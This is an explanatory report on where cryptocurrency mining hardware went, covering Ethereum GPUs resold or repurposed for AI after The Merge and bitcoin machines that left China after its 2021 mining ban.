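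"Flood" is a reasonable word for the livestream sales in China but a poor one for sales on eBay. Tom's Hardware counted about 13,900 eBay sales of the same generation of cards in October, only 8% more than in January, when prices were more than twice as high. Including older models, it counted about 34,000 sales in September and October combined, compared with a mining fleet of perhaps 20 million cards, and many of the cards sold had never been used for mining. Other sales channels may have handled far more, but there are no comparable counts for them.

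Harper had predicted that prices would fall by another 15 to 50% by the end of 2022, with 25% most likely. By October, prices of the four Nvidia cards in the table had fallen 15 to 25% since August, and the decline was slowing. Nvidia wrote in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that The Merge "may have contributed" to more resale of its cards "in certain markets", particularly affecting demand for its cheaper products.

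### From the mining farm to the next owner

Miners with a few cards could list them on eBay, but owners of thousands needed a faster way to sell. Many sellers probably had only a few cards, since The Block described most of Ethereum's network as small-scale and individual miners.

Brokers offered to buy miners' cards in bulk. Bitpro, which buys used computer hardware, advertises in *GPU Mining Rig* that it will buy an entire mining farm, pay on the spot, and usually take the equipment apart within a day. It sends people with a single card elsewhere. Bitpro also refurbishes used parts for resale, so one company can be both broker and refurbisher. In *Sell Your GPU for Cash, Now*, exIT Technologies offers free shipping and payment within ten days. It typically deals in lots worth at least $2,500 and asks that mining rigs come with "verifiable GPU health and clean operation history". These advertisements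 show how the trade works but not how many cards passed through it.

A farm's owner could know a lot about each card, including how long it had run and how hot it got. A broker might receive some of this information and would know who the seller was. The company's purchase order would record the deal. But a broker who buys from several farms and sells the cards one at a time has little reason to tell a gamer which farm a card came from.

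Refurbishing then removes some of the physical evidence. The Tom's Hardware writer serviced a friend's former mining card and brought its memory down from about 105°C to between 74°C and 80°C. Afterwards it ran games as fast as any other RTX 3080 the writer had tested. AleksandarK reported in *Crypto Miners Paint GDDR Memory Chips to Hide Wear and Tear* that some miners were painting over discoloured memory chips before selling their cards.

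Testing a card's speed does not reveal whether it was used for mining either. Rock Paper Shotgun's *There's a flood of cheap ex-mining GPUs* cites tests by the video channel Linus Tech Tips in which cards that had mined around the clock for months were, at worst, negligibly slower than new ones. Buyers therefore often had only the seller's word for a card's history.

A card normally keeps its serial number when it is resold, but tracking the card would require someone to record that number at each sale and compare the records. Tom's Hardware's counts include only models, prices and quantities. A warranty claim is one of the few occasions when a later owner might give the manufacturer a serial number. However, manufacturers issued no warranty on cards made only for mining, because running day and night was hard on the hardware, according to *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations*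 (2018).

Some cards had no ownership record in the first place. The Shanghai shopkeeper told Cao that at the height of the boom, people from mining companies "just walked in the stores with cash" and bought every graphics card in stock. Those cards could have gone from the shop to a farm and then to a gamer without anyone recording a name.

### Did the cards cross borders?

Some used cards surely were sold across borders, but the evidence is only anecdotal. Rock Paper Shotgun mentions auctions in China and South Asia and warns readers about the trouble of importing a card from that far away. This suggests that foreign buyers could at least try to buy the cards, but the article does not document any shipments.

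Something similar happened in 2021, when China's restrictions on cryptocurrency pushed mining farms to close or move. *Cryptocurrency Miners Selling RTX 3060 Cards For 270 USD in China* reported that farms were offering that model for 1,760 yuan, but apparently only to bulk buyers inside the country, with international sales expected later.

Traders had a reason to export cards from China in June 2022. The RTX 3060 Ti sold for $300 to $350 at Chinese auctions and for an average of $461 on eBay, a gap of at least $110 before shipping, tax and the risk of a defective card. The real gap may have been smaller, because Rock Paper Shotgun also found plenty of eBay listings close to the Chinese prices that month, mostly from private sellers with one card each. By October the eBay average had fallen to $320. Imports from China could have contributed to that fall, but so could everything else that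 was pushing prices down.

Even if trade statistics captured every larger shipment of exported cards, they would not show how many had been used for mining, because a used gaming card looks the same to a customs officer whether its owner mined or played games with it.

### Storage and scrap

Very little is known about the cards that miners didn't sell. Some owners stopped mining because their cards had already earned back their purchase price, according to CoinDesk, and others were waiting for coin prices to recover. Harper and Vera expected some people to keep their rigs in case the smaller coins became worth mining. A miner who had spent $1,600 on a card might well have kept it rather than sell it for $560. NiceHash's customers fell from about one million to 600,000 after The Merge, which suggests that many people gave up mining, but the company couldn't know what they did with their hardware.

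Nvidia's mining-only cards were the most likely to be scrapped, because they have no video output and gamers cannot connect a monitor to them. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) estimated that Nvidia had sold between about 460,000 and 640,000 of the 2021 models. Xing divided Nvidia's reported revenue from the cards by their market prices, using three guesses about which models sold best. The real number is probably higher, since Nvidia would have received less than the market price for each card.

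Xing concludes that hundreds of thousands of these cards were thrown away or resold after The Merge. That is plausible, but Xing infers it from how many Nvidia sold and how little use they had left. Nobody counted cards arriving at recyclers. Even if owners had scrapped every one of these cards, that would be only about 3% of a fleet of 20 million.

### How fast the cards stopped, and how fast they sold

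Most of the fleet stopped mining in less than a week. If other coins picked up 41 to 48% of Ethereum's hash rate on the day of The Merge, slightly more than half had already stopped. Ethan Vera, of the mining company Luxor, gave The Block a much lower estimate that day, 20 to 30% of miners. He may have been counting miners rather than hash rate, and he spoke within hours of the switch. The following week, Haig reported in *Proof of Work Mining Craters After Ethereum's Merge* that less than a third of the hash rate had moved to other coins, so more than two thirds had stopped. By November, probably more than 80% had stopped.

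The share of graphics cards that stopped was probably higher still. Old, slow cards earn the least for their electricity, so their owners had the strongest reason to switch them off. It also takes more of these cards to produce a given hash rate. In addition, ASIC miners produced some of the remaining hash rate.

Nobody can put a similar figure on how long the cards took to reach new owners, because that would require knowing both when a given card last mined and when someone else bought it. Blockchains show when hash rate disappeared but not which cards produced it, and eBay records when a card sold but not when it stopped mining. A card sold in June could have gone to another miner and kept mining until September, while one that stopped on 15 September could have sold the next day or still be unsold.

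## How much of the Ethereum fleet became AI computing power?

As far as anyone can tell, very little of the Ethereum fleet became AI computing power. CoreWeave, HIVE and Hut 8 are the best-known companies that mined Ethereum and later moved into AI. All the cards they mined with would make up only about 0.6% of a fleet of 20 million, and most of those cards were probably never used for AI. Other owners rented out small numbers of cards, but nobody has counted them.

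CoreWeave's success in particular makes the conversion look larger than it was, because a mining company can become an AI company while its mining cards go to gamers or the scrapyard.

### CoreWeave changed its hardware

CoreWeave's founders were running a hedge fund when they bought their first GPU in 2016 to experiment with mining. According to Contrary Research, they closed the fund and started a company called Atlantic Crypto in September 2017. In 2019 they began looking for customers outside mining. According to the *Prospectus* for CoreWeave's March 2025 stock-market listing, the company changed its name in December 2019 and launched its cloud service in 2020.

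CoreWeave was already moving away from mining well before The Merge. In 2021 it announced that it had the largest fleet of Nvidia A40s in North America. The A40 is a data-centre GPU with 48 gigabytes (GB) of memory, about five times as much as a typical gaming card. CoreWeave also became the first company to reach the "Elite" level for computing in Nvidia's cloud partner programme. In November 2022, shortly after it stopped mining, it was one of the first clouds to offer the H100, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Among First Cloud Providers to Offer NVIDIA HGX H100 Supercomputers* (2022).

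CoreWeave kept its staff, its experience of running many GPUs and its relationship with Nvidia when it moved from mining to AI, but most of its AI hardware was new. It spent $72 million on equipment in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $8.7 billion in 2024. Even if all the 2022 spending had gone on cards that mined Ethereum, they would account for just 0.6% of the three-year total. By the end of 2024 the company had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres. Most were from the H100's generation, which reached cloud providers too late to mine Ethereum. CoreWeave had also contracted for much more capacity at a bitcoin miner's sites.

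The prospectus does not give the number of mining cards, but its accounts allow a rough guess. CoreWeave recorded $1.43 million of depreciation on its mining business in 2022 before the business closed on 30 September, or about $1.9 million a year. The company was then spreading the cost of its computing equipment over five years, so the mining equipment would have cost about $9.5 million. At $500 to $1,000 per card, including a share of the rest of the rig, that is 9,500 to 19,000 cards. The real number could be lower if CoreWeave depreciated mining cards faster than its other equipment, or higher if the cloud business's cards also mined when they had no paying customer.

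The fate of those cards is less clear. CoreWeave took a $4.5 million impairment charge on the mining business, which suggests it expected to earn little from the equipment. Yet it received only $207,000 from selling equipment that year. Ten thousand cards would have brought in $1 million even at $100 each, so CoreWeave evidently did not sell most of them in 2022. It may have stored them or moved some to the cloud business, where customers also paid for rendering visual effects.

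Press accounts have overstated how much CoreWeave depended on mining by then. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum, but its post-Merge AI focus now has it* (2025) puts mining at 61% of the company's 2022 revenue, dividing $9.7 million by $15.8 million. But the $15.8 million is only cloud revenue, because the company's financial statements report the closed mining business separately. Mining and related services made up about 38% of combined mining and cloud revenue.

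### HIVE tried to reuse its cards

HIVE is a better test of whether the same cards could do AI work, because it still had a large fleet after The Merge and said it wanted to use it. In 2023 the company changed its name from HIVE Blockchain Technologies to HIVE Digital Technologies and planned to use some of its computers for AI (Weiss, 2025, *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*). A company filing that year listed 38,000 Nvidia cards. Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing* reported that a trial of renting them out was earning just over $1 million a year.

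HIVE's $1 million a year in cloud revenue works out to $26 for each card in its fleet. About 1,100 cards in constant use would have earned that much at 10 cents an hour each, and fewer than 250 at 50 cents. Unless customers were paying very little or leaving the cards idle for most of the day, no more than a few percent of HIVE's cards were being used for cloud work at that point.

By August 2026 HIVE's cloud had grown to 5,500 GPUs, earning about $97,000 a day, according to Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud*. That averages 73 cents per GPU per hour. HIVE's new contract to supply 2,304 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for three years works out at about $3.70 per chip per hour. The low average suggests that many of the 5,500 GPUs are older cards, though idle time would also reduce it.

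Some of those older cards may well have mined Ethereum. Medici List's *HIVE Digital Technologies Ltd*, an automated company profile, lists about 5,000 "A-series" and "H-series" GPUs in April 2026. Nvidia sold many A-series professional cards before The Merge, but the H-series came too late to have mined Ethereum. Even if all 5,000 were former mining cards, HIVE would have been using only 13% of its 2023 fleet for cloud work. HIVE may also have used other mining cards for AI work and retired them before April 2026, so the share ever reused could exceed 13%.

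Hut 8's hardware was less suited to AI, because the 20,000 to 60,000 cards it bought in 2021 came from Nvidia's mining-only line. It is unclear how many of them, if any, were later used for AI.

### Why a mining card is poor at AI

Ethereum mining required a graphics card to read its own memory quickly, but it needed little memory by AI standards and almost no communication with the rest of the computer. AI work often needs a lot of both.

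Memory limits which AI models a former mining card can run. AI models consist largely of numbers called parameters, and each one usually takes up two bytes when the model is running. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 GB, plus some working space. Popular mining cards have too little for this model: the RTX 3060 Ti and RX 5700 XT have 8 GB, and the standard RTX 3080 has 10 GB. An H100 has 80 GB. Users can fit the model on these mining cards by compressing it to half a byte per parameter, or 3.5 GB, with some loss of quality.

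Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store the corrections it is making to each parameter. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so even a small model with 1 billion parameters needs 16 GB. Most mining cards could not train a model that size without splitting it up or using a slower method.

Mining rigs also have very slow connections between their cards and the host computer. A gaming PC normally uses sixteen data lanes for its graphics card, but rig builders often used one lane per card so that they could attach more cards to a cheap motherboard. A single lane in these rigs typically carries about 1 GB per second. This made little difference to mining, since each card could make billions of guesses after receiving a few bytes. Owners of ordinary gaming cards could get faster connections by moving the cards to better computers,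 but that meant buying a lot of new equipment.

The mining cards also lack fast links to one another. Nearly all have no direct link, although the RTX 3090 can be joined to one other card. Chips that train a model together need fast links because they must repeatedly combine their corrections to it. Nvidia sells systems that directly link 72 GPUs, and data centres use specialised networks to connect those systems into larger clusters. CoreWeave estimates that a cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need 600 miles of fibre and 80,000 connections.

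Suppose each card did have enough memory for the model with 1 billion parameters. In a standard setup, each card would send about 4 GB of corrections after every training step. That takes less than a hundredth of a second over an H100's direct links, about four seconds over a mining rig's single lane, and more than five minutes over a home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second. Sending the corrections between homes for a training run of 100,000 steps would take a year.

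### The work these cards can do

Former mining cards are much more useful for jobs that split into independent pieces. One card can run a small language model for one user while another serves someone else, and different cards can render different frames of a film. Image generation also suits them. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was released in August 2022, weeks before The Merge, and could run on a gaming card with less than 10 GB of memory.

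Owners can find such work through rental marketplaces. Vast.ai lets people rent out their own machines, including ones with gaming cards, and Salad pays gamers for the use of their PCs. HIVE also rents out some of its GPUs through marketplaces, according to Medici List. Through these services, a card can switch from mining to AI without being sold. Like a mining pool, a marketplace would record only the account that offered the card.

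At first, low demand for AI computing probably limited conversion more than the cards themselves did. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks after The Merge. By then most of the fleet had stopped mining, and many owners had sold their cards.

### An upper bound for the whole fleet

A simple calculation shows how much AI computing power the fleet could have supplied in theory:

H100 equivalents = N × f / F

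where N is the number of cards, f is the arithmetic speed of an average card, and F is the speed of an H100. For the 16-bit arithmetic often used in AI, an H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second.

The number of cards in each case is Ethereum's 900 TH/s divided by the mining speed of one card, because a fleet of faster cards would have been smaller. The table uses the manufacturers' peak arithmetic speeds, in trillions of operations per second, and leaves out ASIC miners.

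| If the fleet consisted of | Mining speed per card | Number of cards | Arithmetic speed per card | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 580s | 30 MH/s | 30 million | 6.2 | 190,000 |
| Half RX 580s, half RTX 3060 Tis | 45 MH/s | 20 million | 19.3 | 390,000 |
| RTX 3060 Tis | 60 MH/s | 15 million | 32.4 | 490,000 |
| RTX 3080s | 100 MH/s | 9 million | 59.5 | 540,000 |

The type of card affects the result less than one might expect. The Nvidia cards can run about twice as fast in a less precise mode that is good enough for some AI work, so a safer upper bound is about 1 million H100s. The middle estimate of 390,000 is still more than the number of GPUs CoreWeave had at the end of 2024.

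For training large models, however, that total is close to meaningless. It adds up the speeds of cards that belonged to different people in different countries, as if they could all work on one problem. A developer would first have had to buy or rent the cards, put them in suitable computers and connect them. CoreWeave puts the useful output of AI clusters at roughly 35 to 45% of their theoretical speed, even with equipment designed for the job. A cluster of mining cards would spend much more time waiting for data. It would also contain many more parts that could break, and the failure of a single component can stop a training run.

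Electricity is another obstacle. At 145 watts each, 20 million cards use 2.9 gigawatts, or about 7.4 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, while CoreWeave's data centres had about 1.4 kilowatts of power per GPU. The actual gap would be wider, because miners often ran their cards at reduced power, which suited Ethereum mining but would slow AI work.

It makes more sense to consider what one owner could have assembled. HIVE had 38,000 cards, one of the largest fleets that any listed company is known to have had. On paper, they would have matched about 740 H100s if they were as fast as the mixed fleet in the table, or about 1,200 if they were all as fast as an RTX 3060 Ti. HIVE's professional cards may have been faster than that.

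Developers have found ways to train models with much less communication, for example by letting each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. This makes slow connections less of an obstacle. But each group still needs enough memory to hold the model and the updates to it, and most of these experiments have used data-centre chips. The old mining fleet could have supplied a lot of computing power for small AI jobs, but it was a very poor substitute for a training cluster.

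### Cards can change after they are sold

Workshops in China have since raised the memory limit on some gaming cards by adding memory, and sold the cards for AI use. These include RTX 3080s with 20 GB instead of the usual 10 GB, and RTX 4090s with 48 GB instead of 24 GB. The RTX 4090 came out after The Merge, so only the older models could have mined Ethereum, and there is no reliable count of how many did.

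Doubling a card's memory lets it run AI models that previously didn't fit, though it doesn't make the card as fast as an H100 or give it the same links to other chips. An RTX 3080 could therefore have gone from a mining farm to a gamer and then to an AI company, with twice its original memory by the end. A sales record that named every owner but identified the card only by its model name would misstate the last buyer's computing capacity.

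## How quickly did bitcoin machines cross borders after China's 2021 ban?

Bitcoin machines started leaving China within weeks of the government's crackdown in May 2021, and some were mining abroad by August. Moving a whole fleet took much longer. Bit Digital, a listed mining company that had begun moving early, got its last machines to North America in November, and in March 2022 it was running only 39% of its fleet.

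The bitcoin network's hash rate had almost fully recovered by December 2021, but machines moved abroad more slowly and less completely than that suggests. Some of the recovery came from new machines, and some probably came from machines that had never left China.

### Four weeks from warning to shutdown

On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". According to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*, the State Council had never targeted mining companies before. Provincial governments then issued the orders that stopped the machines. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, give the dates for the four provinces that did about 90% of China's bitcoin mining:

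- 25 May: Inner Mongolia published eight measures against mining.
- 9 June: Xinjiang ordered miners at industrial plants to shut down.
- 12 June: Yunnan's energy bureau said it would cut off miners' power.
- 18 June: Sichuan told electricity companies to stop supplying miners immediately.

The Sichuan order gave officials until 20 June to close 26 suspected mining companies, according to the translation in CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown*. The Block's *Publicly-listed Chinese mining firm has already sent bitcoin miners to Kazakhstan* reports that BIT Mining, another listed company, lost power at its Sichuan site at 9 pm on 19 June. A national notice on 24 September prohibited new mining projects and made enforcement part of how Beijing judges local governments on saving energy, as Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency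 mining* (2021) explains. By then, most of the mining that officials knew about had stopped.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the network's hash rate fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, was back to 193.64 EH/s on 21 December, and reached a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. Daily estimates exaggerate the swings because they depend on how many blocks miners happened to find that day. The centre's country figures imply monthly averages of about 120 EH/s for June, 121 for August and 188 for January 2022.

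### The Cambridge map

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published the only regular estimates of where bitcoin mining took place, which run from September 2019 to January 2022. The table shows each country's share of the network's hash rate.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
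| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling well before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*), so part of the shift abroad was unrelated to the crackdown. The share could also have fallen without any machines leaving China, if miners elsewhere added machines faster.

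The map relied on four mining pools: BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry. Each pool could see the internet addresses from which its members connected, and it gave Cambridge totals by country. Cambridge then scaled these up to the whole network:

country's hash rate = H × (hash rate the four pools received from that country ÷ the four pools' total)

where H is the network's hash rate. The pools had about 37% of the network in mid-2021, so the method assumes that the other 63% had the same geographical mix. That is doubtful, because miners don't choose pools at random. Foundry is American, and if American miners preferred it, the map would overstate the US share.

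The method can also misplace machines when miners connect through a proxy, a server that passes on traffic under its own address. In August 2021 the map gave Ireland 4.7% of the world's bitcoin mining and Germany 4.5%. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found little or no evidence of growing mining in either country and attributed these shares to proxies. Miners have a reason to choose a nearby server, because a slow connection costs them some income, but a Chinese miner hiding from the police in July 2021 would probably have accepted the loss.

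Data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance strongly suggest that many miners kept operating in China after the ban. Its mining map shows China's hashrate at zero in July and August 2021, then at 30.47 EH/s in September. The Centre acknowledges that nobody could have built hidden mines on that scale in a month. It thinks many miners had used foreign proxies to hide their location, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

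The centre's own numbers support this explanation. Between August and September, its figure for China rose by 30 EH/s while the whole network grew by only about 16. Its figure for the rest of the world therefore fell by about 14 EH/s, at a time when machines were supposedly arriving there. Some mines abroad may have closed, but Cambridge had probably been counting machines in China as foreign. If so, the August figures, which news articles often cite as proof of the exodus, overstate how much mining had left China by then.

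### Two fleets on the move

Company filings are better evidence of how individual machines moved. Bit Digital reported its fleet by location, so we can follow most of its machines through 2021.

At the end of April, Bit Digital owned 43,606 machines, of which 35,090 were in Sichuan, Xinjiang and Yunnan. It sold about 11,000 in the second quarter because they earned too little or were unfit for a long journey, according to The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US*. Another 14,500 were part of the move to the United States, and 9,484 were still in China on 30 June. Together, these three groups account for nearly the whole Chinese fleet.

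Bit Digital says its last machines left China by 30 September, about four months after the State Council's warning, and reached North America by 17 November, about six months after the warning. The company ended the year with 28,475 machines, about 15,000 fewer than in April.

Machines could also face delays after they arrived. CoinDesk's *Bit Digital Has Deployed 39% of Its Crypto Mining Rigs* (2022) reported that the company had 10,462 bitcoin machines and 712 Ethereum machines running in mid-March 2022, with the rest waiting for hosting sites to be finished. Bit Digital already had 6,890 machines in Nebraska before the crackdown. After ten months of moving machines, it therefore had fewer than 4,000 more bitcoin machines running than it had started with in that state alone.

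BIT Mining moved faster but on a smaller scale. In May it had 50,113 machines in Xinjiang and Qinghai. It promised to send 3,000 to Kazakhstan by July, and The Block later reported that 3,819 were running there, or 8% of the fleet.

Both companies had to tell investors about their machines, but most Chinese miners didn't have to. Even Bit Digital's disclosures don't show what happened to the 11,000 machines it sold, nearly a third of its Chinese fleet. A buyer could have run them in Kazakhstan, hidden them in Sichuan or broken them up for parts.

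### What it cost to move a machine

Freight was cheap compared with the machines. In June 2021, a logistics company in Guangzhou flew 3,000 kilograms of mining machines to Maryland and advertised rates as low as $9.37 per kilogram. CoinDesk (2021) estimated the shipment at about 200 machines, since an Antminer S19 Pro weighs 15.2 kilograms. At $9.37 per kilogram, flying one S19 Pro cost about $142 before packaging.

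A new machine could cost about $12,000, according to *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021). The US tariff on machines from China was 25%, or $3,000 at that price, so the tariff could cost twenty times as much as flying the machine there. Owners of used machines would have paid a smaller tariff because their machines were worth less, but it still gave them a reason to consider Kazakhstan or Russia instead.

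Delay was expensive too. At the peak in April, bitcoin miners together earned more than $70 million a day. On a network of about 150 EH/s, a 95 TH/s machine would have earned roughly $44 a day before electricity. If a ship took a month longer than a plane, the owner lost far more income than air freight cost, provided there was somewhere to plug the machine in on arrival.

Hosting sites abroad often had no room for the machines leaving China. Compute North, which hosted miners' machines in Texas, South Dakota and Nebraska, told Ostroff and Yu that it had more requests from Chinese miners than it could accept. It was developing five new sites. Large companies with American partners had priority, and small miners were less likely to find space.

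The machines also needed preparation. Shaking can damage them, and many arrived from rural mines dirty or rusty. Hash House, a company in Shenzhen, cleaned, tested, repaired and repacked them before loading them onto planes.

Many Chinese miners had some practice moving machines because they went from Xinjiang to Sichuan every rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. During the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to Rauchs. Close to half of the country's mining could therefore change provinces within months. Miners who moved abroad also had to clear customs, pay tariffs and find power in an unfamiliar country. Finding power seems to have taken the longest.

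### Did two million machines leave?

The most quoted number comes from a *Financial Times* survey of fourteen large mining companies, which found that they had moved more than 2 million machines out of China. The survey also found that another 700,000 were in storage because they were faulty or not worth shipping (reported in Mott, *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*).

This total is hard to believe. Notebookcheck gives the survey's figures for the three main destinations:

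- Russia: 205,000 machines
- Kazakhstan: 87,849
- United States: 87,200

The top three countries together received about 380,000 machines, less than a fifth of 2 million. Canada came fourth, so it and every country below it received fewer than 87,200 each. To reach 2 million, at least nineteen more countries would each have needed to receive nearly that many.

ForkLog's *Russia receives applications to host 1.8 million miners*, an article about the same survey, may explain the total. The 1.8 million machines in those applications and the 205,000 that arrived in Russia add up to almost exactly 2 million. The total may therefore consist mostly of requests for space, and some owners probably asked more than one host.

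China's hash rate also gives reason to doubt the figure of 2.7 million machines. Before the ban, the country had 46% of about 150 EH/s, or roughly 69 EH/s. If all its machines had averaged 56 TH/s, as Bit Digital's did, China would have had about 1.2 million of them. The number could have been higher if other miners had older equipment, but 2.7 million machines would imply an average of 26 TH/s.

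The country figures are more believable, though they depend on a few large companies. BitFuFu, a mining company backed by the manufacturer Bitmain, shipped 80,000 machines to Kazakhstan, 91% of the survey's total for that country. In Russia, the hosting company BitRiver alone had 200,000. These are probably reasonable counts of what those companies moved, but they leave out everyone else.

### Kazakhstan, Russia and the second move

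Kazakhstan was close to China, had cheap electricity and at first welcomed the miners. Its hash rate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. By November it was short of power, and a local mine operator said some miners were leaving for Russia and the United States, according to Fortune (2021). The government cut miners' power allowance by up to 95%, according to Vice's *How Bitcoin Mines Were Airlifted From China to the US*. In January 2022, a week-long internet shutdown during mass protests forced mines to stop. Officials also raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered miners.

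Mining in Kazakhstan soon largely recovered, and Cambridge's figure for January was 24.79 EH/s, only 9% below the peak. But some owners were leaving. The head of a Kazakh industry association told Forkast that about nine companies had started moving equipment out of the country in a single week. BitFuFu was also leaving for North America, so some of its machines may have crossed two borders in about a year.

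Russia seems to have received more machines than it could run. Its hash rate fell from 13.56 EH/s in August to 8.74 EH/s in January, although it was the survey's top destination. BitRiver told the *Financial Times* that the shortage was now of space rather than equipment. If the arrival counts are right, tens of thousands of machines may have sat idle there, and a map based on hash rate would not have included them.

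The cheapest machines appear to have gone elsewhere. Notebookcheck reports that expensive models tended to go to richer countries, while people in Caracas used older, power-hungry Chinese ones because Venezuelan electricity was cheap. This is what one would expect, since an ASIC miner's resale value depends on the buyer's electricity price.

### Moved, hidden or new?

The table gives a rough account of the recovery, based on Cambridge's shares. It starts from a pre-ban network of 150 EH/s, close to the centre's figure for January 2021. All values are in EH/s.

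| | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69 | 0 | 40 |
| United States | 25 | 43 | 71 |
| Everywhere else | 56 | 78 | 77 |
| Whole network | 150 | 121 | 188 |

By January, countries outside China had gained 67 EH/s, almost exactly what China had before the ban. The entire Chinese fleet may not have moved, though, because the map also shows 40 EH/s running in China that month. If those were mostly old machines that had stayed, no more than about 29 EH/s could have left, and at least 38 EH/s of the growth abroad, more than half, would have come from new machines.

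The number of machines that had moved and were running was probably lower still. Some were idle, like most of Bit Digital's. Some owners kept theirs in storage, hoping the policy would change, according to CoinDesk (2021). Officials also confiscated some. Alex Loh, a miner, told The Star that they had seized about 3,000 of his machines in Inner Mongolia (*Bitcoin miners pivot to South-East Asia after China crackdown*, 2024).

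The estimate of 29 EH/s depends heavily on the January figure of 40 EH/s for China, which electricity data cast doubt on. George and colleagues compared electricity use in the four main mining provinces with use in the rest of China, before and after the ban, adjusting for weather, seasons and each province's existing trend. From the ban to July 2023, monthly use fell by an average of about 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in each mining province, or 4,679 GWh across all four.

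That is about as much as all the mining there should have used. Cambridge estimated bitcoin's worldwide electricity consumption at about 130,000 GWh a year in spring 2021. China's 46% share comes to roughly 5,000 GWh a month, and the four provinces accounted for 90% of that, or about 4,500 GWh. Taken at face value, the electricity data suggest that nearly all mining in those provinces stopped and never came back.

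There are good reasons to doubt the estimated falls in electricity use. Given the margin of error, the true fall could have been half as large. Miners may also have moved to other Chinese provinces, which would have raised electricity use in the comparison group and made the fall look bigger. And Sichuan's electricity use did not fall. George and colleagues suggest that miners there switched to small dams outside the main grid. But if official statistics miss those dams, the switch should have lowered Sichuan's recorded use.

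Chinese officials clearly thought some mining continued after the ban. In Jiangsu they linked about 4,500 internet addresses to illegal mining, a fifth of them at public institutions, according to a news report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2021). The operations used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for about 8,000 old Antminer S9s. Even if all the machines had been modern S19s, they would have produced only about 1% of the 30 EH/s that Cambridge attributed to China in September 2021. A year after the ban, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) required the city's data centres to inspect themselves and sign a pledge not to mine. Bitcoin News still ranked China third for bitcoin mining worldwide in late 2025.

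Between 29 and 69 EH/s of China's old fleet may therefore have left the country or stopped for good. The lower figure applies if Cambridge was right about hidden mining, and the upper figure if there was hardly any.

### What customs records add

Customs data record shipments, so proxies cannot distort them. George and colleagues used Chinese export records to compare mining equipment with similar products, such as scanners and keyboards. They also compared countries that already did a lot of mining with those that didn't. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to the high-mining countries rose 30% relative to the comparison groups. The increase for the United States was about three times the average for the other five high-mining countries. In separate American records, imports of mining machines rose 58% relative to similar products.

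The Chinese data show an extra $33.8 million of exports to the United States each month, close to the extra $39.1 million of monthly imports from China in the American data. The increase peaked several months after the ban. George and colleagues conclude that it mainly reflected growing American demand rather than Chinese owners getting rid of idle machines.

The extra trade was also far too small to explain the growth in US mining capacity. US hash rate rose by about 45 EH/s between June 2021 and January 2022, which would take some 470,000 machines at 95 TH/s, or 67,000 a month. The extra $33.8 million a month comes to about $500 per machine. Sellers may have declared low values for used machines, but most of the new machines were probably ones that US companies would have imported even without the ban.

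The International Monetary Fund study by Komaromi and colleagues covers many more countries. They collected monthly export records from January 2018 to August 2023 and looked for mining machines under two Chinese product codes, 8471.41.90 and 8471.50.40. They left a third code, 8473.30.90, out of their main analysis because its low prices suggested parts rather than whole machines. They replaced the 32% of mainland exports that went to Hong Kong with Hong Kong's own re-exports under the matching codes.

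For each country they then built an index of import volume:

I(t) = 100 × Σ sᵢ × qᵢ(t) / q̄ᵢ

Here qᵢ(t) is the quantity of product i imported in month t, q̄ᵢ is its monthly average in 2018, and sᵢ is its share of the country's spending in 2018. Suppose a country spent 75% on one product and 25% on another. If imports of the first triple and imports of the second stay the same, the index rises from 100 to 250.

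The codes cover various kinds of computers and processing units, so an ordinary server could fall under the same heading as an Antminer. Komaromi and colleagues deal with this mainly by studying sudden surges, which ordinary computer purchases are less likely to cause. They also checked their results against Cambridge's map. Countries with a larger share of the imports tended to have a larger share of the hash rate, even after adjusting for the size of their economies. This is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses, but the figure for any one country could still be wrong.

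Imports grew by 43% in the median country in 2021. Argentina's imports in 2021 and 2022 were about eight times their average for the previous three years. Kazakhstan and its neighbour Kyrgyzstan were among the countries whose imports grew most relative to the size of their economies.

Most of the import surges began in 2020, before the crackdown. Bitcoin's average price roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2021. Komaromi and colleagues measured how far each country's imports exceeded their earlier trend, and this measure rose by 0.76 for the median country. Their model predicts a rise of 0.75 from changes in bitcoin's price, its volatility and the cost of machines alone. The model doesn't include the ban, so those variables may have absorbed some of its effect. Even so, most of the boom seems to have come from miners buying new machines because bitcoin was worth more.

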